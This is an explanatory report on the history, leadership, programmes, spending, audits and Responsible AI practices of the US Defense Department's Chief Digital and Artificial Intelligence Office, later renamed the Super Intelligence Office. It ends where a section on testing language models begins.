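# The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, from JAIC to the frontier-AI contracts

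## What is the office, where did it come from and who has run it?

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the adoption of data and artificial intelligence across the US Department of Defense. It dates from February 2022, when the department began to merge several smaller organisations. The best known of these was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which had opened in 2018. In November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (SIO).

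The office belongs to the headquarters staff around the Secretary of Defense. It writes policy on data and AI, runs software and data platforms that the whole department shares, helps others buy and build AI tools, and develops methods for testing them. Its head is also the department's chief data officer and chief AI officer. The charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), lists 41 duties, ten of which begin "In coordination with". Much of the job is coordination because most military AI belongs to the services, the combatant commands that run operations, or the defense agencies. The department calls these its components, and the office has only limited power to give them orders. Its history is therefore largely about whom its head answers to, what it may buy and whose data it may see.

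### Project Maven and the founding of JAIC

The Pentagon's first prominent AI project, Project Maven, began in 2017, before the department had a central AI office. Bob Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, started it to apply machine learning to drone surveillance video. Google worked on it under an initial $9 million contract but decided in 2018 to withdraw, after employees objected that the software could help target lethal strikes. Work countered that it could also save lives, for instance by preventing strikes that would cause collateral damage.

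According to GovAI's *JAIC*, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers from companies, universities and nonprofits, had already called in October 2016 for a more permanent, central and well-funded organisation for applied AI. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the memo creating JAIC on 27 June 2018.

He put the new centre under Dana Deasy, the Chief Information Officer, who ran the department's networks and computing. According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), components had to "coordinate" with Deasy, not get his approval, on each AI initiative worth more than $15 million a year, and they kept control of smaller projects. Google's first Maven contract would have fallen below that threshold, although the company expected the work to grow to $250 million. JAIC was also to supply common standards, tools, data and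 expertise, and to run "National Mission Initiatives", large projects on problems that several services shared. Shanahan made Maven the first of these. Others dealt with predictive maintenance, disaster relief, the health of service members and business processes.

Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation, welcomed the memo but told Breaking Defense that it was still unclear what role the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the official in charge of new technology, would play. The department redefined that role in 2025.

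### The commission and JAIC's rise

JAIC's first director was Jack Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general who had led Project Maven and is no relation to Patrick Shanahan. He started in December 2018 and built the centre from nothing. JAIC could not sign its own contracts, so it usually went through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, or the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. In May 2020, a month before he retired, Shanahan said this arrangement was slowing JAIC down.

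Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, with Work as his deputy. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) argued that good local projects were not producing change across the department, and would not without pressure from its top leaders. It recommended that JAIC's director report to the Secretary of Defense or, by delegation, to the deputy secretary. It also recommended that the director remain a three-star officer with operational experience, senior enough to deal with the services as an equal. Finally, it proposed a steering committee on emerging technology, chaired jointly by the deputy secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking national intelligence official.

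Within a year, Congress adopted the new reporting line. The annual defense policy act moved JAIC from the Chief Information Officer to the deputy secretary, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021). The act also addressed Shanahan's complaint by giving the director authority to spend up to $75 million on AI through fiscal year 2025, according to C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020). Nand Mulchandani, JAIC's chief technology officer, was acting director from June 2020 until October, when Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps, another three-star officer, took over.

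The proposed steering committee fared worse, because Congress allowed the Secretary to set one up but did not require it, left the intelligence official off the list of members, and set the committee to expire in October 2024. Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) shows that Work was still pressing for the original version in April 2021. The fiscal year 2022 act gave the Director of National Intelligence a joint say over which technologies count as emerging, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 216*.

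The commission's final report, in March 2021, went much further. It recommended making the department "AI-ready" by 2025, spending about $8 billion a year on AI research and development, placing an AI development team at every combatant command, and making JAIC the department's "AI accelerator". JAIC and the Chief Data Officer did start an AI and Data Accelerator for the combatant commands that year, which looks like partial adoption. The House Armed Services Committee passed 11 amendments that drew on the commission's work. Groen said the department still had to build the foundations for the larger goal of a force that runs on AI throughout. "We are not at that point yet," he said, in remarks that Defense Daily reported. On this evidence, the department most readily adopted the commission's proposals for reorganisation, which were also the easiest to carry out.

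Groen changed how JAIC chose its work. He told reporters that under Shanahan the centre had "built technologies and then tried to find a market for them". His "JAIC 2.0" would start with problems the services already had and develop or supply technology to address them.

### The merger of 2021–2022

JAIC's work overlapped with that of three other headquarters teams that dealt with data and software. On 8 December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered that a single official, the Chief Digital and AI Officer, lead all this work and report to her. The new office opened on 1 February 2022, and Hicks set out its functions that day in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). It was to lead strategy and policy for data, analytics and AI, remove obstacles to their adoption, provide the digital infrastructure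 that components need, spread proven tools, and send technical help in a crisis.

Each part brought people and products, and most brought a useful legal power. JAIC contributed its AI projects and its authority to buy. The Chief Data Officer had a statutory right of access to all of the department's data and had produced the department's 2020 Data Strategy, which aimed to make data easy to find, share and trust. The Defense Digital Service was a small team of technologists, many on short tours from industry, that could ask for waivers from departmental regulations. It was known for Hack the Pentagon, a 2016 programme that paid outside hackers to find flaws in military websites. The comptroller's office contributed the team behind Advana, a data platform that began as a financial management tool. DefenseScoop also counts Maven among the merged programmes.

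The merger was incomplete at first. The defense policy act for fiscal year 2020 required the Chief Data Officer to report through the Chief Information Officer, so Hicks could move the data staff into the new office but not the Chief Data Officer, who had to work with the new office's chain of command while reporting up another. John Sherman, the Chief Information Officer, served as acting head, barely a year after Congress had taken JAIC away from that post. The office reached full operation on 1 June 2022, five days before its first permanent head started work. Hicks had wanted a draft charter by 1 June, but she did not approve the final one until 18 November 2024, and the office ran on memos until then. The charter resolved the split in reporting by making the head of the office the Chief Data Officer as well.

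### Who does what in the Pentagon

Several Pentagon bodies work on AI, and in 2022 Hicks divided the policy work among them largely by stage of development. Under the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering leads from basic research up to developmental prototypes. The office leads from operational prototyping, when people try a tool in something like its real setting, into everyday use. The Chief Information Officer remains responsible for the cloud, networks and cybersecurity.

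Most of the department's basic AI research happens at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). For fiscal year 2021, the department requested $459 million for DARPA's AI work and $290 million for JAIC, according to NSCAI. The Defense Innovation Unit looks for companies that already sell something the military could use. The services own the weapons and software that their people operate, and they run their own AI programmes. For example, DARPA could pay for the research behind a tool, the Defense Innovation Unit could find a company that makes it, the office could put it on a shared platform, and the Army could train soldiers on it. In practice their roles overlap. The office, the acquisition staff and the Defense Innovation Unit all deal directly with industry, for instance.

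### The heads of the office

| Head | Post | In office |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Shanahan | Director, JAIC | December 2018 – June 2020 |
| Nand Mulchandani | Acting director, JAIC | June – October 2020 |
| Michael Groen | Director, JAIC | October 2020 – May 2022 |
| John Sherman | Acting head, CDAO | February – June 2022 |
| Craig Martell | Head, CDAO | June 2022 – March 2024 |
| Radha Plumb | Head, CDAO | April 2024 – January 2025 |
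| Douglas Matty | Head, CDAO | April – December 2025 |
| Cameron Stanley | Head, CDAO, now SIO | Since January 2026 |

No head of the office has yet lasted two years. Craig Martell, who had run machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft, was the first civilian appointed to lead the Pentagon's AI work on a permanent basis. He cared most about data quality and preferred to work with one agency at a time. Under him the office published an adoption strategy built on an "AI Hierarchy of Needs", which put the groundwork for lasting AI before AI itself. It also took over a series of military exercises, the Global Information Dominance Experiments, to find out what was stopping commands from sharing data.

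Radha Plumb came from the department's acquisition staff and turned her attention to the office's purchasing methods. Her main initiative, Open DAGIR, was meant to let many companies build on common data platforms. Douglas Matty arrived in April 2025, three months after she left. During his eight months in charge, the office signed contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, opened the generative AI site GenAI.mil to the department's staff, and stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary.

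Cameron Stanley has organised the work around "Pace Setting Projects", some with deadlines as short as 90 days. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, now Stanley's principal deputy, raised the same worry about data as Martell, saying in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that none of the AI the office was fielding would succeed unless the department put its data in order.

### The move of August 2025

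On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office down a level, so that it reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, instead of to him. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". Feinberg's stated aims were to put AI strategy, development and use under one official, link research more closely with operations, settle who maintains and funds the big AI platforms, and simplify management.

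Jack Shanahan, by then long retired, objected that whatever the intent behind such a move, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." Other critics feared new bureaucratic hurdles. The office replied in a notice, CDAO (2025), that the change would speed up AI adoption across the department. A defense official told MeriTalk that it would create an "innovation engine" running "from laboratory to battlefield", and the department denied that it would add layers of review.

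The two sides are partly talking about different things. The officials have a point about the handover from prototype to everyday use. Hicks's division of labour had put those two stages under different chains of command, and one person is now responsible for both. Shanahan is concerned about the office's influence over the services and commands, none of which work for Michael, and a smoother handover from the laboratory does not increase that influence.

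The limited precedent favours Shanahan. The Defense Innovation Unit once reported to the same under secretary, and senior defense officials reportedly concluded that this had "impeded its influence". Congress then ordered that its director report directly to the Secretary. Secretary Pete Hegseth's overhaul has since aligned the unit with Michael's operation again, as described in the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* (the department adopted that secondary name in September 2025). The overhaul did the same with the Strategic Capabilities Office, which the AI commission had cited in 2020 as proof that reporting directly to the top works. DARPA is also under Michael, so the AI office at least no longer ranks below its closest counterparts. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could have its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO),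 compare how different reporting structures affect the fielding of AI.

### The new name

The office changed its name in November 2026, after a September executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far beyond today's, but the order does not reflect such a technical advance or change existing AI law. Stanley called the new name "a clear signal" of the department's direction and said that the office's programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption.

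The rebrand changed the office's website more than its work. The site moved from AI.mil to SI.mil, and Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that its leadership page now named only Stanley and Mapes. An earlier CDAO page also listed the chief of staff, the deputies for warfighting, intelligence, enterprise and policy, and the directors of the data platform and of the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for command and intelligence.

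Pentagon spokespersons would not tell Vincent who ran the Maven system. An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, the director on the earlier list, no longer ran it and that several other senior posts were empty. Savan Kong, a former chief experience officer of the department, accepted that new teams reorganise but said that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail".

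## What has it built and bought, and what has it cost?

The office's two most prominent products are Maven Smart System, command and intelligence software made by the data company Palantir, and GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's staff access to commercial chatbots. Private companies supply the core of both. JAIC had tried to provide more of the technology itself, including a development platform that the department later dropped. The department's budget request for fiscal year 2027 reflects the same shift toward private suppliers, with more than $1.5 billion to expand the use of Maven.

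### JAIC's tools and its development platform

JAIC began its National Mission Initiative on predictive maintenance with H-60 helicopters, using engine data to warn crews of faults before a part failed. For disaster relief, it developed software that traced the edge of a wildfire in aerial video. These were fairly small tools, and each needed data, computing power and security approval before anyone could use it.

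The Joint Common Foundation was JAIC's attempt to provide those things once for everybody, through a cloud platform where teams from any component could build and test models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommended a roadmap for finishing the platform and bringing users onto it. By January 2023 officials had merged key parts of it into Advana and given GAO a roadmap. Although GAO lists its recommendation as "implemented", the office confirmed in September 2025 that the department had stopped supporting the platform and had developed other tools for the same needs.

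### Advana and the commands' data

Advana has lasted longer. It gathers records from the department's many separate business systems so that staff can search and compare them. It spread well beyond its original financial work, and users added tools that, in Mapes's view, did not always serve the department as a whole. The department has since reorganised Advana into three parts and renamed it the War Data Platform. Mapes wants it to focus on supplying well-kept data for AI tools and to run fewer applications of its own.

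A shared platform is of little use to a command if it doesn't contain that command's data. Under the AI and Data Accelerator, the department sent data specialists to its combatant commands to find out what data each one held and help organize it. Technical experts were to follow and help the commands apply AI to that data.

### Experiments in command and control

The commands also need to share data. The department plans to do this through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which would connect the sensors, weapons and decision-makers of all the services and, where possible, those of allies. A Navy commander could then see a target that an Air Force drone had found and choose an Army missile to hit it.

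The Global Information Dominance Experiments tested parts of this plan. Northern Command, which defends the United States itself, started them in 2020, and the office took them over in 2023. Staff at several commands worked through a shared scenario with new software. Repeating the exercise every few months let developers fix problems and try again. In February 2024 Hicks announced that the department had a first working version of CJADC2, which she called a "minimum viable capability".

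In May 2024, the office announced Open DAGIR, a commercial arrangement in which the government would keep ownership of its data, one company could run the underlying platform, and others could sell applications that worked on it. The office started with Palantir's platform.

### Maven Smart System

The name Maven now covers two programmes. The original one uses AI to detect objects in images, and much of it moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. Maven Smart System is Palantir's software for combining such detections with other intelligence on a shared map. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a demonstration that Stanley gave in March. In it, a user marks an object on the map as a detection and moves it into a workflow. The system proposes ways to strike it,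 the user picks one, and the order can go ahead from the same screen. Stanley said decision-makers had previously needed eight or nine separate systems.

Palantir's May 2024 contract allowed up to $480 million of work over five years, initially for five combatant commands. A year later the department raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. By March 2026 every combatant command used the software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

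The number of Maven users doubled during 2026, from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Much of this growth came after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Stanley said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That figure indicates the pace of the campaign, but it is hard to tell from it how much Maven contributed or whether the targets were the right ones.

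On 9 March 2026 Feinberg ordered the department to make the system a "program of record" by the end of September. Such a programme has its own budget line and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. In the same memo he moved the system's administration from the geospatial agency to the office and asked Emil Michael to consider whether a new CJADC2 programme office should eventually take it over.

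People who follow Maven disagree about whether this will help. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thought the new status would push the services to organise training and maintenance. But she also thought Maven had grown so fast because it had "very little structure", and worried the change could squash innovation. A former senior defense official supported the proposals but warned that making Maven the main platform for command and control could lock the department into Palantir for a decade. Open DAGIR offers only partial protection, because the applications it lets other companies sell still depend on the underlying platform.

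### Buying through Tradewinds

Ordinary federal contracts can take two years to award, according to Department of Veterans Affairs officials cited in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Tradewinds, the office's route for buying data and AI products, is meant to be much faster.

Suppose a small company sells software that spots errors in orders for spare parts. It submits a video of up to five minutes explaining the problem and how its product solves it. Government reviewers score the pitch against set criteria. If it passes, the video goes into an online marketplace, labeled "awardable", where officials from across the department can watch it. An Army supply office that likes the product can then negotiate a price and terms and sign a contract without running a new competition, because the review has already met that requirement. The label does not guarantee a sale, however,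 and the company may wait indefinitely for one.

Some purchases take the form of "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. They give the government and the contractor more freedom over intellectual property and accounting, which attracts companies that do not normally work for the government. GAO warns that they can also reduce accountability and transparency. In July 2025 the department used them for its four frontier-AI contracts, each worth up to $200 million.

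### From Task Force Lima to GenAI.mil

The department approached generative AI cautiously at first. In August 2023 Hicks set up Task Force Lima within the office, and it collected possible uses for the technology from across the department and studied their risks. In December 2024 the office closed the task force and announced a successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which it would run with the Defense Innovation Unit. The cell had about $100 million for pilots in areas such as planning, logistics and procurement.

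Before GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, some staff had access to chatbots that the military had developed or adapted itself, the best known being the Air Force's NIPRGPT. GenAI.mil replaced this approach with commercial models for the whole department, including its contractors. It started with Google's Gemini, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but the company's dispute with the department prevented it. The three models are allowed to handle sensitive unclassified information, and the department intends to offer frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks too.

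Officials have given several figures for the site's use:

- In June 2026 Michael put the number of staff using commercial AI tools at 1.5 million, up from 80,000 in December 2025, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*.
- By early July GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.
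- On 22 September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, again gave a figure of 1.7 million, out of 3 million personnel. He estimated that about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day, as Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported.
- Two days later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from a top official.

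The last two figures conflict, because the site cannot have had more users in one week than in its whole history. Mazol may have been repeating the July total. He also dated the 80,000 users to the beginning of Trump's second term, almost a year earlier than Michael did. More than half of the department's staff have almost certainly tried the site, and Mazol's half a million is probably the better guide to how many rely on it.

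There is less evidence about what they gain. Michael said that AI could cut the staff time needed to draft a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. These are anecdotes from people promoting the technology, and Rogelberg concluded that the quality of the work was still uncertain.

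By April 2026, staff had also created 100,000 AI agents on the site to carry out tasks for them. All this use takes computing power, and Stanley told the September conference that the shortage "scares me". He wants the department to match the size of each model to the job so that it does not pay for more than it needs.

### Two strategies

The office's 2023 adoption strategy replaced the department's 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy. It named five broad results that better data and AI should bring:

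- a clearer view of the battlefield;
- more adaptable planning;
- faster and more precise strikes;
- reliable supply;
- more efficient administration.

Most of its goals concerned the groundwork for these, such as better data, shared infrastructure, skilled staff and fewer policy barriers. It let the components choose many of the projects.

Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 gave the office seven specific "pace-setting projects" instead. CDAO describes them as follows:

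| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways of fighting with, and against, AI |
| Agent Network | Use AI agents in planning and managing battles |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve military simulations with AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours, not years" |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more responsive, with results that people can interpret |
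| GenAI.mil | Give all staff access to frontier models |
| Enterprise Agents | Develop a standard way to build and use agents in office work |

The strategy also required the office to make new models deployable within 30 days of their public release. By that standard, GenAI.mil was slow to add suppliers. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini, but adding them took almost nine months.

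The newer strategy makes it easier to see whether the office has delivered something, but some projects are much easier to judge than others. GenAI.mil is running, and by May 2026 the office had asked companies for Swarm Forge proposals, but it is hard to say what would count as success for Project Grant. The groundwork from 2023 remains just as necessary, since Agent Network and Enterprise Agents both depend on good data. Vincent found that the redesign of the office's website in November removed basic details of its current priorities, which made progress harder to track.

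### What it has cost

The figures below cannot easily be added up to give the office's total spending, because they are requests or plans and cover different things. The JAIC figure comes from NSCAI. The figures for the office's own research lines come from HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* and related pages, which reproduce defense budget entries. The figures for Mission Command Applications, the programme that pays for Maven licences and related software and engineering, come from DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026).

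| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $290 million requested | JAIC | NSCAI |
| 2024 | $615.2 million requested | The office's main research and development line | HigherGov |
| 2024 | $34.4 million requested | A separate line for military intelligence | HigherGov |
| 2024 | $17.2 million requested | Management support | HigherGov |
| 2025 | $371.8 million requested | The office's main research and development line | HigherGov |
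| 2025 | Over $103 million planned | Mission Command Applications | DefenseScoop |
| 2026 | Over $240 million planned | Mission Command Applications | DefenseScoop |
| 2027 | Over $2 billion requested | Mission Command Applications, including over $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven | DefenseScoop |

The main research line fell by about 40 percent between the 2024 and 2025 requests. The department can move work between budget lines, so this does not necessarily mean that the office shrank. Budget officials attributed the increase for Mission Command Applications to Maven's change from a quickly deployed product to a permanent programme, and they plan to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years.

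ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* gives a much lower five-year figure for Maven and a related weapons network. The yearly amounts DefenseScoop found would total more than $9.6 billion over the same period, although they also cover other software. The two totals probably draw on different parts of the budget.

Computing is another expense. Mazol said the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. It has therefore asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a plan for government-owned, contractor-run data centres. Officials on an Army AI project told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the infrastructure it will need for years afterwards.

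### What auditors have found

In 2020 the department's Inspector General reported that JAIC still had work to do on basic governance, including a standard definition of AI and a central record of projects. The same audit found that military components and contractors did not consistently apply security controls to their AI data and technology.

GAO's 2022 audit of the department's AI strategy found similar gaps. None of the department's nine AI strategies and plans fully described the money and other resources they would need, and its inventory of AI projects left out classified work. GAO has closed six of its seven recommendations. The remaining one is to issue guidance defining each component's responsibilities when components work together on AI. The office had planned to issue this guidance after its charter, but the charter had to be revised after the August 2025 reorganisation. In August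 2026 officials expected to finish both documents by April 2027, five years after GAO's request.

The department has also struggled to identify its AI workforce. Its 2020 AI Education Strategy sorted people into six groups by how they work with AI, such as leaders who set policy, specialists who build models and staff who use the tools. Each group would get different training. To apply such a plan across the department, managers need to know which people and posts belong in each group. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify them. The department had described the relevant jobs but had not assigned anyone to finish the work, which included adding codes for those jobs to its personnel systems.

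All three of GAO's workforce recommendations were still open at its last update, in September 2025, although the department had partly addressed one by improving its staffing plan. The department aimed to finish assigning codes to the jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money to do so.

GAO's April 2026 review examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies. Four of the acquisitions were military, namely the geospatial agency's part of Maven, NIPRGPT and two Army projects. None was the office's own purchase, so the review is better evidence about the department's buying habits than about the office's. Officials said the early Maven contracts lacked clear requirements, so the geospatial agency could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. Later contracts included more precise terms. On one of its projects, the Army refused a supplier's proposed licence fees of around $300,000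 per combat vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

Other buyers could learn from both cases, but the department had no rule requiring officials to record such lessons. GAO recommended that it create one and share the results with other agencies, and the department agreed. A 2022 strategy on Responsible AI had also required the office to develop a toolkit for buyers, with standard contract language and criteria for evaluating AI systems, but the toolkit was still in development in September 2025.

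## How does it check that military AI is reliable and lawful?

The office does most of its checking indirectly. It writes guidance, builds testing tools and advises project teams, while the components that own an AI system test it and decide whether to use it. The department calls this approach Responsible AI, which means designing, testing and using AI in line with five ethical principles from 2020. Officials have since developed those principles into detailed procedures, but many of the procedures are voluntary, and by 2026 the office had few people left to help anyone follow them.

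### From five principles to 64 tasks

The Defense Innovation Board proposed the principles in 2019, and Secretary Mark Esper adopted them, slightly reworded, in February 2020. They cover office work as well as combat. In shortened form, CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* gives them as follows:

| Principle | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use |
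| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand how a system works and where its data came from, and others can audit both |
| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life |
| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch off any that misbehave |

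The board wanted the department to avoid unintended bias, but in the final text the department promised only to take steps to minimise it. The weaker promise is easier to check, because a team can't prove that a model has no bias but can show what it did to reduce it.

Even so, the principles are too general to test a product against. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* says they are not enough to put Responsible AI into practice in development, purchasing and operations, and treats agreeing on definitions as one of the first tasks. For example, an engineer might take "reliable" to mean that a model gives consistent results on a test set, while a commander might take it to mean that the model works at night in the rain.

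Kathleen Hicks took the next step in a memo of May 2021, which set six priorities, or "tenets":

- governance, with oversight and accountability in each component and across the department;
- warfighter trust, built through training, testing and monitoring;
- attention to risk throughout a product's development, purchase and use;
- official requirements for new systems that reflect the principles;
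- cooperation with industry, universities and allies;
- a workforce that understands Responsible AI.

JAIC had already begun the work with allies in 2020, when it set up the AI Partnership for Defense, in which the United States and a dozen other countries share their practices. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) reports that the office later made a version of its Toolkit for NATO.

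In June 2022 Hicks approved the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divided the tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to particular organisations. According to GAO, the office provides central guidance, and the components do most of the work with staff and money they find themselves. One of the first tasks the components finished was appointing Responsible AI leads.

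The office has little power to make them do the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's latest review, said that people building military AI understood that the tenets were important, but that a memo is "not a department instruction" (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

### One project through the Toolkit

The office released the Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023 to help individual projects apply all this. The toolkit is a website with a long series of questions and a list of more than 70 tools, most of them open-source. It builds on guidelines that the Defense Innovation Unit published in 2021 after trying out the principles on its own prototypes.

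Suppose a team wants software that recognises armoured vehicles in drone video, a form of automatic target recognition. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* divides such a project into seven stages.

In the first, intake, the team looks for lessons from similar projects, lists the laws and policies that apply, plans any legal reviews and identifies a senior official who will be accountable for the ethical, legal and safety risks. It also decides how much direct human control the system needs. For instance, the software might be allowed to draw a box around a vehicle, but an analyst has to confirm what the vehicle is before anyone treats it as a target.

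During ideation, the team turns the military need into measurable requirements. For "find tanks", it lists conditions such as altitude, weather and camouflage, and sets a required level of performance in each. The team also writes "statements of concern", notes of a sentence or two on what might go wrong, with an estimate of how likely and how serious each problem is. For example, the model might confuse buses with troop carriers in images taken from above. The team keeps these notes until the end of the project and adds ways to reduce each problem and measure the result.

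In the assessment stage, the team has to decide whether missed detections or false alarms matter more for this use, because reducing one often increases the other. A missed vehicle may leave soldiers exposed, and a false alarm may put civilians in danger. The team also checks whether its images resemble the places where the system will operate, whether they are out of date and whether the people who labelled them introduced a bias, and records the answers on a "data card". It must also consider whether AI suits the job at all, and plan how to stop the system or return to an earlier version.

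The team then builds or buys the software, including tools for measuring its behavior. Testers check the separate parts first, then the whole system. They give the model distorted or deliberately altered images, look for signs of poisoned training data and, where it makes sense, bring in a red team, a group that tries to make the system fail. Some tools estimate how well the model can interpret a given image. If a vehicle looks unlike anything in the training data, the software can flag it instead of classifying it. The office cites this as an example of how a project can apply the "governable" principle.

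Before deployment, the team tests the system on the hardware that troops will use, trains the troops in the system's limits and sets up a way to report incidents, with protection for whistleblowers. Once the system is in use, the team monitors it, retrains it when needed, sets conditions for retiring it and records lessons for other projects. By this stage the team should have a file that an outsider can follow, containing data and model cards, risk assessments, test results and statements of concern.

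It is less clear who can stop the project if the file shows problems. The Toolkit marks some questions as "gates" that the team should settle before moving on, but Johnson and Hanna describe these as recommendations, and CDAO states that the Toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. Each task has one accountable person who gives final approval, so a programme's own leaders can halt it.

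Outside the programme, an authorizing official can withhold the Authority to Operate, the security approval a system needs before use. Military lawyers must also review new weapons under the law of war. The Toolkit can supply evidence for these reviews, but a team can pass them without using it, so its influence depends a good deal on whether reviewers ask for its records.

Two complaints in GAO's latest survey suggest why teams may find the process difficult. A Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were not available in classified settings, and an Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data or algorithms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The office had planned classified versions of the Toolkit in early 2024. Two years later its website listed only two security levels, IL2 and IL5,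 neither of which covers classified work, and a target-recognition team would probably need a higher level.

The Air Force's problem is harder for the office to solve. A team can't fill in much of a data card if the supplier won't reveal what data it used, and the buyer should demand that information before signing the contract.

### Advice on testing and independent testing

The office develops test methods that others can use. For example, its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability produces publicly available software and frameworks for testing AI. By September 2025, its Responsible AI work also included technical support for partners and red-teaming of frontier models, as Johnson (2025) described in a keynote.

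A different official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, independently oversees the testing of major weapons. Congress created the post in 1983 so that someone outside the weapons programmes would check whether weapons work under realistic conditions and report to lawmakers. If the drone software became part of a major weapon, the AI office might help the team design the test, and the director's staff would judge whether the testing was adequate.

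The director now has far fewer people to do this. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Staffing had recovered to 45 by September. Hegseth argued that the staff did redundant work that the law did not require, and he expected the cut to save $300 million a year.

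GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the director's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff took on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They told GAO that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Halting a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

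The number of programmes under the director's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some had finished testing or ended and others had merged, so the drop does not mean that 92 active weapons lost their independent check. More worryingly, the director's list in February 2026 included only 15 of about 110 efforts in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a route for developing and fielding equipment quickly. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests required by law.

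Neither the audit nor the news reports identify a faulty weapon that got through as a result, and GAO did not look specifically at AI. But one of the two directorates the director's office closed had handled emerging technologies. The remaining staff may struggle most with software that changes after its first test, because someone has to keep retesting it.

### Trying out language models

Testers can count how often target-recognition software is right because its job is narrow. Chatbots are harder to test because they can answer almost any question in many different ways, and many of their faults appear only in conversation. In 2024 the office tried several ways of finding these faults.

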